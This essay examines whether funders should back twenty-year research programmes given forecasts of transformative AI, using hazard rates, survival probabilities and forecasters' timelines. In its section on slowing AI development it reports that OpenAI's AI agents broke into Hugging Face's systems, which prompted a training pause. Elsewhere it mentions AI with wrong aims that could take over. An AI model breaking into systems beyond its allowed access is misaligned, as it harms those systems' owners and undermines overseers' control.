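# Planning long projects when transformative AI may arrive first

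## The argument against a twenty-year project

Some research and policy programmes, such as founding a scientific field, doing foundational research or building a political movement, can take about twenty years to produce results. Anyone planning one now has to consider that artificial intelligence may change the world so much before then that the results will be of little use. Some funders and researchers have concluded that long programmes are no longer worth starting, while others think that conclusion is much too hasty.

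A funder might receive a proposal in the autumn of 2026 to build a new field of science. The applicants need money every year, expect few practical results in the first decade, and think governments and companies will start to act on the field's findings in about 2046. The funder likes the plan, believes the applicants can carry it out, and worries only about the 2046 date.

Wild Animal Initiative, which tries to establish wild animal welfare as an academic science, is in nearly the same position as the applicants. Its strategy director suspects that the field will need about twenty years to grow from its present small size into one that regularly informs advocacy and that decision-makers take seriously. The organisation has publicly asked whether it should change its strategy because transformative AI might arrive early.

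### Terms

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation. *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for the research group Forethought, gives some rough signs of it, such as AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. The better-known term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI about as capable as a human in all areas. Ord prefers the higher threshold of TAI because plans that come to fruition after it are likely to suffer serious disruption.

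An AI timeline is a forecast of when TAI, or some other named milestone, will arrive. A "short" timeline here means arrival within about ten years. Before ChatGPT, people used the word for roughly ten to twenty years, so older writing can be misleading.

A project's deadline event is the development after which the project can no longer deliver what its planners wanted. For now, we take this event to be the arrival of TAI. The survival probability, S(t), is then the chance that TAI has not arrived after t years, and S(20) is the chance that the funder's programme finishes before TAI arrives.

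The last term is the hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. *The benefit of intervening sooner* (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, 2022) uses a hazard of 5% a year as its example. The event there is a catastrophe caused by AGI, but the arithmetic is the same for any event. Out of a hundred possible futures, the event happens in five in the first year, which leaves 95, and in 5% of those 95 in the second year. About 60 futures remain without the event after ten years and about 36 after twenty, so S(20) is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The number remaining falls to half in a little under fourteen years. At a hazard of 10%, it falls to half in under seven years, and only about 12 futures remain after twenty.

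### The argument

The case against funding the programme has four premises and a conclusion.

1. TAI will probably arrive before the programme ends.
2. The programme is worth little until it ends.
3. Little of what it has produced by then will keep its value after TAI arrives.
4. Quicker work could use the same money and the same people.
5. So the funder should not fund the programme.

One can accept premise 1 without believing the boldest forecasts. Ord's median for TAI is 2038, meaning he thinks it is as likely as not to arrive by then. Even Ege Erdil, whom Ord picks as a good example of someone with long timelines, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

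Premise 2 is about a project's payoff profile, which is how its value is spread over the years. Some projects deliver a little every year. The troublesome ones deliver nearly everything at the end, because each stage depends on the one before. Wild animal welfare work is mostly like this. For most wild species, nobody knows how to measure an animal's welfare, or whether the animal has any. Until somebody does, nobody can tell how a change in the environment affects the animal's welfare, so nobody can act with confidence. If the work stops after ten years, it may have produced some good measurements but helped hardly any animals.

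Reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to choose or alter the genes of future children, is an even clearer case. Benson-Tilsen wants it because he thinks more intelligent people would have a better chance of keeping AI from destroying humanity, but the children would have to grow up first. In his *FAQ* (2026) on whether AGI will come too soon for the field to help, he considers the objection that people born today would still be children when AGI came, or would have barely begun to contribute. He accepts much of this, writing that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI comes within fifteen years.

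Premise 3 concerns the work already done when TAI arrives. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (2025), by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, collects the arguments behind this premise in order to dispute them. If AI turns out well and does what people want, it can finish the research itself, faster and better, and people's unfinished work saves it very little. Wild Animal Initiative takes this possibility seriously in its own field, where advanced AI might solve in a handful of years problems that the organisation had expected to take fifty to a hundred. If AI turns out very badly, everyone is dead or worse off than dead, and a half-built science of animal welfare helps no one. If AI does neither but upsets politics, markets and people's values so much that a plan from 2026 no longer fits, it would have been better to save the money and make a new plan afterwards.

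Only one of these futures can happen, but the funder does not have to know which, because the programme's unfinished work loses most of its value in each.

The conclusion does not follow without premise 4. A programme with a one-in-three chance of finishing in time is still worth funding if the money has no better use. The argument therefore needs a competing use for the money, and there usually is one. In Benson-Tilsen's field, objectors say that anyone who wants more intelligent humans should look for methods that work on adults, because children would take twenty years to grow up. In animal welfare, *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* considers campaigns to win welfare commitments from companies, and efforts to reduce the demand for meat, whose effects its author expects to reach farms soon enough to matter.

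Ord does not support the argument as a whole, but he gives another reason for haste. Fewer people work on AI safety and governance now than probably will later, so an extra person achieves more now. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk that slow work comes too late. His point further strengthens premise 4 for a funder whose alternative is work on AI.

*Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (2025) gives the same conclusion as general advice. The post, addressed to the movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, asks whether current projects in animal welfare and in global health and wellbeing would still be worthwhile in a world transformed by AI. It says those that would not are "unlikely to be the best use of resources".

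People often confuse this argument with a simpler one, that AI is so important that everything else should give way to it. The simpler argument would apply even to a programme that was certain to finish on time, because work on AI would outweigh it. In the argument above, AI undercuts the programme by reducing what it delivers. Rethink Priorities discusses only undercutting, and one reader objected in the comments that outweighing was the claim that mattered. For the twenty-year programme, outweighing is relevant only to premise 4, and only if the quicker work that the funder has in mind is work on AI.

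### Who reasons this way

Benson-Tilsen says funders have told him several times that they do not want to pay for reprogenetics because AGI is coming too soon for it to matter. He doubts they have estimated the probability, but guesses that if they had, it would be something like a 90% chance of AGI in the next twenty years.

Several animal welfare donors and advocates have said that they now favour work that produces results quickly, because they expect TAI quite soon. At an effective altruism conference, Rethink Priorities heard from people working outside AI who had begun to doubt their own projects. It has also heard potential funders question the value of investing in anything but AI. It describes pressure on projects to show either large results within a couple of years or a plan designed for a world that already has AGI.

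Grantmakers have also taken up the theme, as in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (2026). One commenter thought its suggestions reasonable but found it strange that someone could move so far towards short timelines without asking whether to stay in non-AI grantmaking at all.

Ord once applied this reasoning to his own work. He hesitated before writing *The Precipice*, his book on the risks to humanity's survival, because he feared AGI might be too close. After it came out, he thought for a while that there was no longer time to write another book.

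People do reason this way, but it is hard to say how much money has moved as a result. Rethink Priorities calls its own evidence anecdotal, and Benson-Tilsen wants support for the field that the funders turned down. None of these accounts includes a count of refused grants. A reader who commented on the Rethink Priorities piece had the impression that funding for global poverty and animal welfare was holding up, while funding for threats to human survival other than AI had fallen dramatically. If that is right, and AI is the reason, the argument has affected some causes much more than others.

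### The simplest formula

Behind the argument lies a very short calculation. The expected value of a project is its average value over all the possible futures, each counted according to its probability. If the programme pays V when it is complete and nothing otherwise, and the only thing that can stop it is TAI, then:

Expected value = S(20) × V

Suppose the finished programme would be worth 100 units of whatever the funder cares about. At a hazard of 5% a year, its expected value is 36. A two-year project that would be worth 50 units has about a 90% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 45. By this reckoning, the funder should choose the two-year project.

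The result depends heavily on the forecast. If the chance of TAI within twenty years is 90%, the figure Benson-Tilsen attributes to the funders, the long programme is worth 10 units. At 40%, it is worth 60, more than the quick project would be worth even if it were certain to succeed. The result also depends on the length of the project. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years from first plan to real influence, and he puts the chance of TAI within five years at about one in five. A new book therefore keeps about 80% of the value he would have given it if he had ignored AI, and he now thinks he had overrated the case against writing one.

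The formula is very crude for a twenty-year programme because S(20) combines two judgements in a single number. To test premise 1, a planner has to decide which event would end this particular project's usefulness, which may not be TAI, and then estimate the chance that the project finishes before that event.

The formula also leaves out any results before the end, which is right only if premise 2 is exactly true. Wild Animal Initiative already sees a few areas where research could lead to action fairly soon, such as wildlife fertility control and better practice in pest management. So the planner has to ask what the programme would have produced if it stopped after five or ten years.

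The formula also gives no value to any use of the work after TAI arrives, which relies on premise 3. Some unfinished work might be useful to the AI systems that take over the research, or to the people who direct them. Measurements from living animals might be one example, because someone has to go out and collect the blood samples.

Premise 4 depends on the quality of the alternatives. The formula gives a value for one project, but the funder has to compare at least two. The alternative may be a different, quicker project, or the same programme begun some years later, when AI tools have made the work faster.

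The formula also leaves out the funder's right to stop, which affects whether the conclusion follows from the premises. It treats the programme as a single purchase, made in 2026 at the full price. In practice, a funder can pay for two or three years, watch what happens in AI and in the field, and then decide whether to continue. Even someone who accepts all four premises about the whole programme may have reason to pay for its first few years.

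## Which event is the deadline, and when it may come

TAI covers several changes that could come years apart, and a project may survive some of them quite well. It is therefore too simple to treat the arrival of TAI as the deadline for every project, as this report has done so far. A planner has to identify which change would end the value of their particular project before asking when it might happen.

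### The event that ends a project's value

People who give a date for advanced AI often have different events in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, lists several in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Some people mean the year a system first has a particular ability, and others the year AI takes over AI research. Still others mean the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out, or the year everyone is dead.

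Four events matter most to someone planning a long project. The earliest is probably the full automation of AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calls the AI that would achieve this a superhuman AI researcher. A company that had one would rather have no human researchers than have the best in the world and no AI. When this happens, life outside the company could at first look much the same.

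AI that could take over from humanity might follow within months, since the automated researchers would be working on better AI. Outsiders might not notice, because a system that could take over may never try. Mass unemployability also requires businesses to adopt the AI, and many jobs need robots as well as software. Doubling the world's rate of technological progress requires laboratories, factories and permission to build things, so it could come some years after the AI that makes it possible.

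Nobody knows how long these gaps would be. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulates the gap between an AI that can replace a company's programmers and one that matches top experts at nearly everything. He caps the gap at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, using each option equally often. In a quarter of his runs, he also requires the gap to last at least six months.

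For example, a student might begin a doctorate in autumn 2026 and expect to finish in 2031. If she wants the degree for the career it opens, her deadline is the year employers stop hiring people for that career, which may come earlier for a programmer than for a field geologist. If she wants to make the discovery in her thesis, her deadline is the year an AI system could make it in an afternoon, which might come while she still has a job.

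A theory of how to make AI safe probably has an earlier deadline. Suppose a small group thinks it can work out, in ten or fifteen years, how to build an AI whose aims stay the same as it becomes more capable. The theory is useful only if somebody applies it before AI systems that people cannot control start designing their successors. The deadline is therefore close to the full automation of AI research, even if AI has not yet taken people's jobs or sped up medicine. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the right aims, and that using one with the wrong aims to build better AI would be extremely dangerous.

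A medical cohort study is nearly the opposite case. Researchers recruit, say, 50,000 middle-aged people, take blood samples, and record who develops dementia over the next twenty years. No AI can make the participants age faster, so fully automating AI research in 2030 would not make the study pointless, and might make its data easier to analyse. Mass unemployment might endanger the funding, but the participants would still be there. The study's deadline is a cure for dementia, or a catastrophe. Faster technological progress would bring a cure sooner, but not immediately. If the pace doubled in 2038, the study's last eight years, to 2046, would produce roughly as many medical advances as sixteen years at the old pace, and these might or might not include a cure.

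So someone who expects AI research to be automated in 2028 can consistently give the cohort study a good chance of mattering in 2046, but should give the safety theory very little chance of arriving in time. The new field the funder is considering lies between them. Its value depends on governments and companies acting on its findings, so its deadline comes when AI can supply the same findings sooner, or when the people who were supposed to act no longer make the decisions.

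### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts and revises them every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) covers the automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known forecaster, moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

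By August the group had a new way to estimate the date, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) set out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. It starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method uses uplift minus 1 and assumes that this number doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months, and the uplift that marks the automated coder at 20. The number then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives a date in the spring of 2028.

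The date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August 2026, the same calculation would give the spring of 2029. If it made them twice as fast but each doubling took ten months, the date would be early 2030.

Two other methods, which used company revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete, gave similar dates. The AI Futures Project found this somewhat encouraging, though the same few people had guessed the inputs to all three. Halstead thought the combined model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he cut these to 60% and 80%.

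The forecast dates moved again in November, after METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively estimated that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

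Five days later Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward sharply. They infer from METR's findings that AI has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Before the study, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In August Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the forecasters expect one in 2027.

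Larger groups of forecasters give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts and of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which it published in June 2026, reported a median of 2050 from the experts and 2047 from the superforecasters for a demanding kind of AGI. In July, Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, listed earlier dates than the panel's.

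| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 | Unclear whether it allowed for a deliberate slowdown |
| Halstead, AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | Development goes as fast as is technically feasible |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
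| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027, "but not so far under" | None stated |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over and is doubling the rate of progress | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | None stated |
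| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | AGI arrives before 2100, to which the panel's median gives 80% |

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different events. An automated coder in 2028 is compatible with a general AI system in 2032. But the forecasters also disagree about timing. AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks is at least as demanding a milestone as the institute's AGI. Lifland and colleagues give it roughly even odds before 2028, while the panel's medians are about twenty years later.

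One way to choose between them is to look at their record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and careers, compares forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a little. This is a good reason to think the panel's dates are somewhat late. It isn't conclusive, because a forecaster can underestimate next year's models and still be right that the last few human abilities will take decades to match.

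### Ord's case for a broad forecast

Ord's essay for Forethought starts from this disagreement. He thinks most people should spread their probability over a wide range of years instead of trying to decide whether timelines are short or long.

Ord gives two arguments for a broad range of dates. First, the forecasters who disagree are intelligent and well informed, and they come from different fields with different evidence. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that nearly all the forecasters outside it see things less clearly, which is hard to know from one's own position. Second, the forecasters' own distributions are already broad, although people tend to quote a single year from each.

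Kokotajlo, a leading believer in short timelines, is the clearest example because he publishes his whole distribution. In early 2026, when Ord was writing, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential terms, with 28% in the present term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. That leaves 24% for the years after January 2037, more than a decade after Ord wrote.

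Researchers who build AI are no more certain. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of them in 2022 and 2023 about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Ord notes that the combined forecast shortened by about 30% between the two surveys, but its 80% interval still ran from years to centuries.

Ord's own interval means roughly a 10% chance that TAI arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. He warns against using this wide range as an excuse for not preparing. If experts tell a mayor that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor cannot plan as though it will stay quiet, even though it probably will. People also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it will probably last until the events arrive.

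Ord arguably gives too much weight to disagreement itself. Todd found that some forecasters had been wrong in the same direction for eighteen months, which gives a planner less reason to weight their forecasts as heavily as others'. Ord's median also predates the METR study. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now put the chance of the event happening before 2028 at 35–65%. Kokotajlo had earlier given it only a 27% chance by the end of 2028, so his probability for the late 2030s must have fallen.

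These are reasons to move a broad forecast earlier, but not to make it narrow. The AI Futures forecasters shifted their forecasts a long way in the three months to November, and they could shift them back. In August they judged progress to be running at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, and in November they judged AI's contribution to be five months ahead of that scenario. In an August interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord still thought AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and wanted people to prepare both for next year and for after 2040. Mowshowitz expects much faster progress than Ord does but gives similar advice. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it fails should nothing decisive happen in 2027.

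### Demski, Benson-Tilsen and the evidence of 2026

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate between Benson-Tilsen and the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, shows why estimates differ. Demski thought there was about a 50% chance that AI would be rapidly improving itself without limit by 2029. Benson-Tilsen asked how anyone could be so confident.

Demski began by noting that the best language model wrote about as well as an elementary school child in 2018 and had reached the level of a graduate student by 2024. He said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped there. Benson-Tilsen replied that it might not be a coincidence, because the models learn from text that humans wrote and could easily stall at the human level. Demski agreed that this defeated the simple version of his argument.

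Demski then gave a better one. AI companies had changed their methods when the old ones approached a limit. Models that only imitate text can at best match the people who wrote it. In 2022 companies began training models on human judgements of their answers, which raised the limit because people can often recognise a better answer than they can write. In 2024 they began training models on problems that a computer can mark, which raised the limit to whatever can be tested, and that may be far above human ability. He saw no reason to expect this change to be the last.

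His forecast only requires AI to become good enough at programming and research to speed up the work on its own weaknesses, not to match people at everything. Companies can afford many failed attempts at this, since they lose only money when a training method fails and can then try another.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that a general intelligence needs several deep ideas about how minds work, and that nobody has shown we have most of them. Evolution found such ideas through an immensely long and varied search. Benson-Tilsen concluded from language models' fluency that fluent conversation takes less general intelligence than everyone had thought, whereas many people had concluded that we were close to general intelligence.

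He also doubted that automation would help much. A very good scientist might have the kind of idea he has in mind once in a lifetime, and ten times as much free time would not produce ten times as many. Working faster also does not help if the companies are not working on those ideas. He put the chance that their present line of work leads to AGI by 2030 below 4%. Like Ord, he ends with a spread-out forecast, but he bases it on ignorance about the missing ideas rather than on disagreement among experts.

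The two also disagreed about the years after 2030, which matter more to a twenty-year programme than the years before. Benson-Tilsen asked why Demski did not expect the same chance of decisive AI arriving every year. Demski answered that AI progress depends on exponential growth in spending, which cannot continue past about 2030 unless something extraordinary happens. If decisive AI has not arrived by then, progress should slow. The AI's absence would also be some evidence that present methods do not lead to it. Someone who shares Demski's view can therefore expect a few very dangerous years followed by a much safer decade, which a constant yearly chance cannot represent.

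METR's study is the best evidence so far on Demski's claim that AI would speed up AI research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports the study's central estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and they saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is broadly the feedback Demski described. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, says she thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

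The evidence has weaknesses. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other companies. Most of the measured tasks have clear answers. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

Benson-Tilsen can accept the whole finding and keep most of his view. He had said explicitly that he was not making claims about how fast the companies could do what they were already doing. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying METR concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. Those may be the kind of contributions that Benson-Tilsen thinks AI cannot make. Staff who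 used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about twelve times as productive, while progress had only doubled. They may overestimate their productivity, or much of the research may depend on something that extra productivity does not supply.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* offers some support for each side. It compares time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes in half its attempts. On software tasks whose results are easy to check, the horizon seems to be around twenty times longer than on METR's standard tasks. On typical internal work at AI companies, it is two or three times shorter. Demski had predicted that AI would go furthest where people can test the results, and Benson-Tilsen would say that nobody has an easy test for a deep new idea.

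The events of 2026 have made Demski's early dates more plausible, and a chance below 4% by 2030 now looks too low to plan by. They are much weaker evidence about how long AI would take if Benson-Tilsen is right about the missing ideas. A planner can give weight to both views. In the debate, Benson-Tilsen quotes Demski as giving 60% by 2030, and someone who thought the two equally likely to be right would average 60% with 4% and get about 32%. That is a serious risk, but it leaves about a two-in-three chance that the programme will still be running in a world without such AI in 2030.

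### Moving the date

All of these dates depend partly on what people decide to do, and in 2026 several AI companies paused some of their own work. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained that month in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI stopped training its latest models until it was confident of better safeguards, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*.

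The pauses were short. By December OpenAI had a newer frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz discusses in *AI #197* (2026). The doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic was for a year that included the company's pause.

Calls for a longer slowdown have also grown. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the leading AI companies to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Amodei has since published a second essay proposing legislation, and OpenAI has suggested a way to measure progress that could help companies pace it. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. Ord, who is much less sure that the danger is close, also supports a moratorium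 on superintelligence and a deal between the United States and China that each side can verify.

If these efforts succeed slightly and move every date in the planner's forecast back by one or two years, the outlook for the programme that ends in 2046 changes little. At a hazard of 5% a year, a one-year delay raises its chance of finishing before TAI from 36% to about 38%, and a two-year delay raises it to about 40%. For someone confident that the deadline will come in 2027, even a two-year delay doesn't make the final result more likely, because 2029 is still seventeen years before the programme ends.

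A short delay matters far more to a project that would otherwise finish just too late. If the student's deadline moves from 2030 to 2032, the doctorate she finishes in 2031 will be in time. The long programme still gains two more years of whatever it produces along the way, and its funder gains two more years to watch what AI does. But the delay may be shorter than the pause that causes it, because companies could make up some of the lost time afterwards if they keep buying chips and improving their methods while training stops.

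A lasting agreement to ban TAI could help the programme more than a certain delay of two years, even if the agreement is unlikely. Suppose the planner sees a one-in-five chance of a ban that starts soon and holds until 2046, and otherwise keeps the 5% hazard. The chance of reaching 2046 without TAI then rises from 36% to about 49%. For some slow projects, the main question is what people would use so much time for.

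A planner should count the chance of a deliberate slowdown in AI development only once. AI Futures bases its recent dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development, so a planner who relies on them has to add that chance. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute ask when the event will actually happen, so their forecasters should already have allowed for it.

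## The chance that the project finishes first

Once a planner has chosen a deadline event and has some idea of when it may come, they estimate S(t), the probability that the event has not happened by the time the project finishes. The arithmetic is short, but planners can easily average the wrong numbers, and over twenty years that mistake can reverse the decision.

### A constant hazard

Call the hazard rate h. The chance of getting through any one year without the event is 1 − h, so the chance of getting through t years is:

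S(t) = (1 − h)ᵗ

If the hazard changes over time, the planner multiplies the separate yearly chances together instead.

Suppose a quick project produces value Q immediately, and a long project that needs the same resources produces value V after twenty years. Their expected values are equal when S(20) × V = Q, so the break-even multiple, V/Q, is 1/S(20).

| Hazard per year | S(5) | S(10) | S(20) | Break-even multiple at 20 years |
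|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 67% | 1.5 |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 2.8 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 8.2 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 87 |

If transformative AI has a 3% chance of arriving each year, a twenty-year programme needs to be almost twice as good as one that delivers its benefits immediately, which many long projects could plausibly manage. At 10% a year, it needs to be eight times as good. Doubling a project's length squares the required multiple, so a ten-year project at 10% needs to be only 2.9 times as good.

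Few quick projects deliver their value immediately. With a constant hazard, only the difference in length matters, so a twenty-year programme must be worth enough to offset eighteen more years of risk than a two-year project. At a 5% annual hazard, it must be worth 2.5 times as much. In the example that opened this report, the two-year project was the better choice because the finished programme was worth only twice as much, 100 units against 50.

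### When the hazard is uncertain

Nobody knows the true hazard. Suppose a planner gives a 50% chance each to a fast case, where the hazard is 20% a year, and a slow case, where it is 2% a year.

Of a hundred possible futures, fifty are then fast and fifty are slow. After twenty years, TAI has still not arrived in about 33 of the slow futures and fewer than one of the fast ones, so S(20) is about 34% and the break-even multiple is about 2.9.

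If a planner averaged the two hazards first and put the result, 11%, into the formula, the chance of finishing first would come out at about 10% and the break-even multiple at more than ten. The planner would then wrongly conclude, from the same beliefs about AI, that the programme needs to be more than three times as good as it really does.

The shortcut fails because each year without TAI makes the slow futures more likely, which lowers the overall hazard. In the first year, the hazard is 11%. If five years pass without TAI, most of the remaining futures are slow ones, and the hazard for the following year is about 7%. After ten years it is 4%, and after twenty it is little more than 2%.

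The planner should calculate S(20) separately for annual hazards of 20% and 2%, then average the results, because in this example the planner doesn't know which hazard applies, but it stays the same for all twenty years. Averaging the hazards themselves would be correct if a coin toss decided each year whether that year's hazard was 20% or 2%.

In this example the slow case supplies 98% of the programme's expected value, so doubling the hazard in the fast case, from 20% to 40%, lowers S(20) by only about half a percentage point. Doubling it in the slow case, from 2% to 4%, lowers S(20) from 34% to 23%. If the hazards keep their original values but the planner becomes 80% confident of the fast case, S(20) falls to 14%.

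A forecast that moves from 2029 to 2027 can therefore be alarming but change a twenty-year plan little. The effect on the plan depends on whether the evidence behind the forecast makes a long wait less likely or only makes an early arrival earlier. METR's findings at Anthropic probably do both to some extent, because they make it harder to believe that AI cannot speed up its own development.

Something similar happens when the danger is concentrated in the next few years, as Demski expects. He gives a 60% chance of decisive AI by 2030, which is about four years away. If the same hazard continued until 2046, S(20) would be 1%. If it fell to 3% a year after 2030, because companies could no longer increase their spending so quickly, S(20) would be about 25%. The 3% is only an illustration, but it shows that two people who agree about the next four years can still differ by a factor of about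 25 on the chance that the programme finishes first.

Because most of the value lies in the slow futures, the applicants should also design the programme for them. Ord describes how the world might differ if TAI has not come before 2035. The leading AI companies and the core technology could have changed, unemployment could have reached double digits, and voters might accept rules on AI that they would reject today. He suggests being more open to approaches that would not work now, and less keen on those that depend on the details of the present. A programme that ends in 2046 should not depend on the plans of one agency or the support of one minister. V in the formula should be the programme's value in the futures where it finishes, which may be higher or lower than its value in a world like today's.

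### Ord's book and the twenty-year programme

Ord's book is the simplest real example of the formula. It has a one-in-five chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80% of its expected value, and its break-even multiple is only 1.25. An author with a good reason to write a book should rarely give it up over a 20% loss.

The same forecast gives a twenty-year programme a much lower chance of finishing first. A one-in-five chance over five years is equivalent to a hazard of 4.4% a year. If that hazard stayed constant over all four five-year periods, S(20) would be 0.8⁴, or 41%.

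However, the hazard in Ord's forecast is not constant. His median of 2038 means that S(12) is 50%, so the hazard has to average about 6.5% between the fifth and twelfth years. He also gives a 10% chance that TAI takes more than a century, so the hazard after 2038 has to average less than 2%. S(20) would be 29% if the higher rate lasted until 2046, and 43% if the lower rate began immediately after 2038. His forecast therefore probably implies an S(20) between these values, and a break-even multiple between 2.3 and 3.4.

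It is hard to say how often a long project is that much better than the alternatives. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. On his forecast, a ten-year project needs to be about 1.75 times as good as one that produces results immediately, so the guess seems reasonable. He doesn't give a guess for twenty-year projects, but the proportion would presumably be lower.

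Some long projects easily meet the required multiple because they attract people who attract others. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities. After seventeen years, more than 10,000 people had joined, and Ord thinks it has done thousands of times as much good as he would have done by carrying on alone. That is far above every multiple in the table. But Ord is describing a success in hindsight, and a funder choosing among new proposals has to account for the ones that would never grow. If, AI aside, a field has a one-in-ten chance of becoming established, its value on success has to be ten times as high to give the same V.

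### Projects that run late

This report has so far assumed that the programme takes exactly twenty years, but large projects usually take longer than planned. *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), by Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner, reports that only 8.5% of the more than 16,000 projects in Flyvbjerg's database kept to both their budget and their schedule. An earlier study of 245 large dams by Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that eight in ten finished late and that the dams took 44% longer than planned on average.

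The record of dam overruns gives planners reason to doubt a proposal that assumes everything will go to schedule, although a new scientific field has no opening day by which to judge whether it is late. A 30% overrun would be modest compared with the average for dams, but it would extend a twenty-year programme to 26 years. At a 5% annual hazard, the chance of finishing before TAI would fall from 36% to 26%, and the programme would lose more than a quarter of its expected value, even before counting the extra cost.

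At a 10% hazard, the same six-year overrun cuts the chance of finishing first from 12% to 6%. In the example with equally likely hazards of 20% and 2%, it cuts the chance only from 34% to 30%, because most of that chance comes from the 2% case, where six more years add less risk.

A planner who is unsure of the length should again average the survival probabilities. At a 5% hazard, S is 46% for a programme that takes 15 years and 28% for one that takes 25. If the two lengths are equally likely, the average is 37%, slightly better than the 36% for a programme that takes exactly 20 years. Uncertainty about length does harm only because overruns are more common, and often larger, than early finishes.

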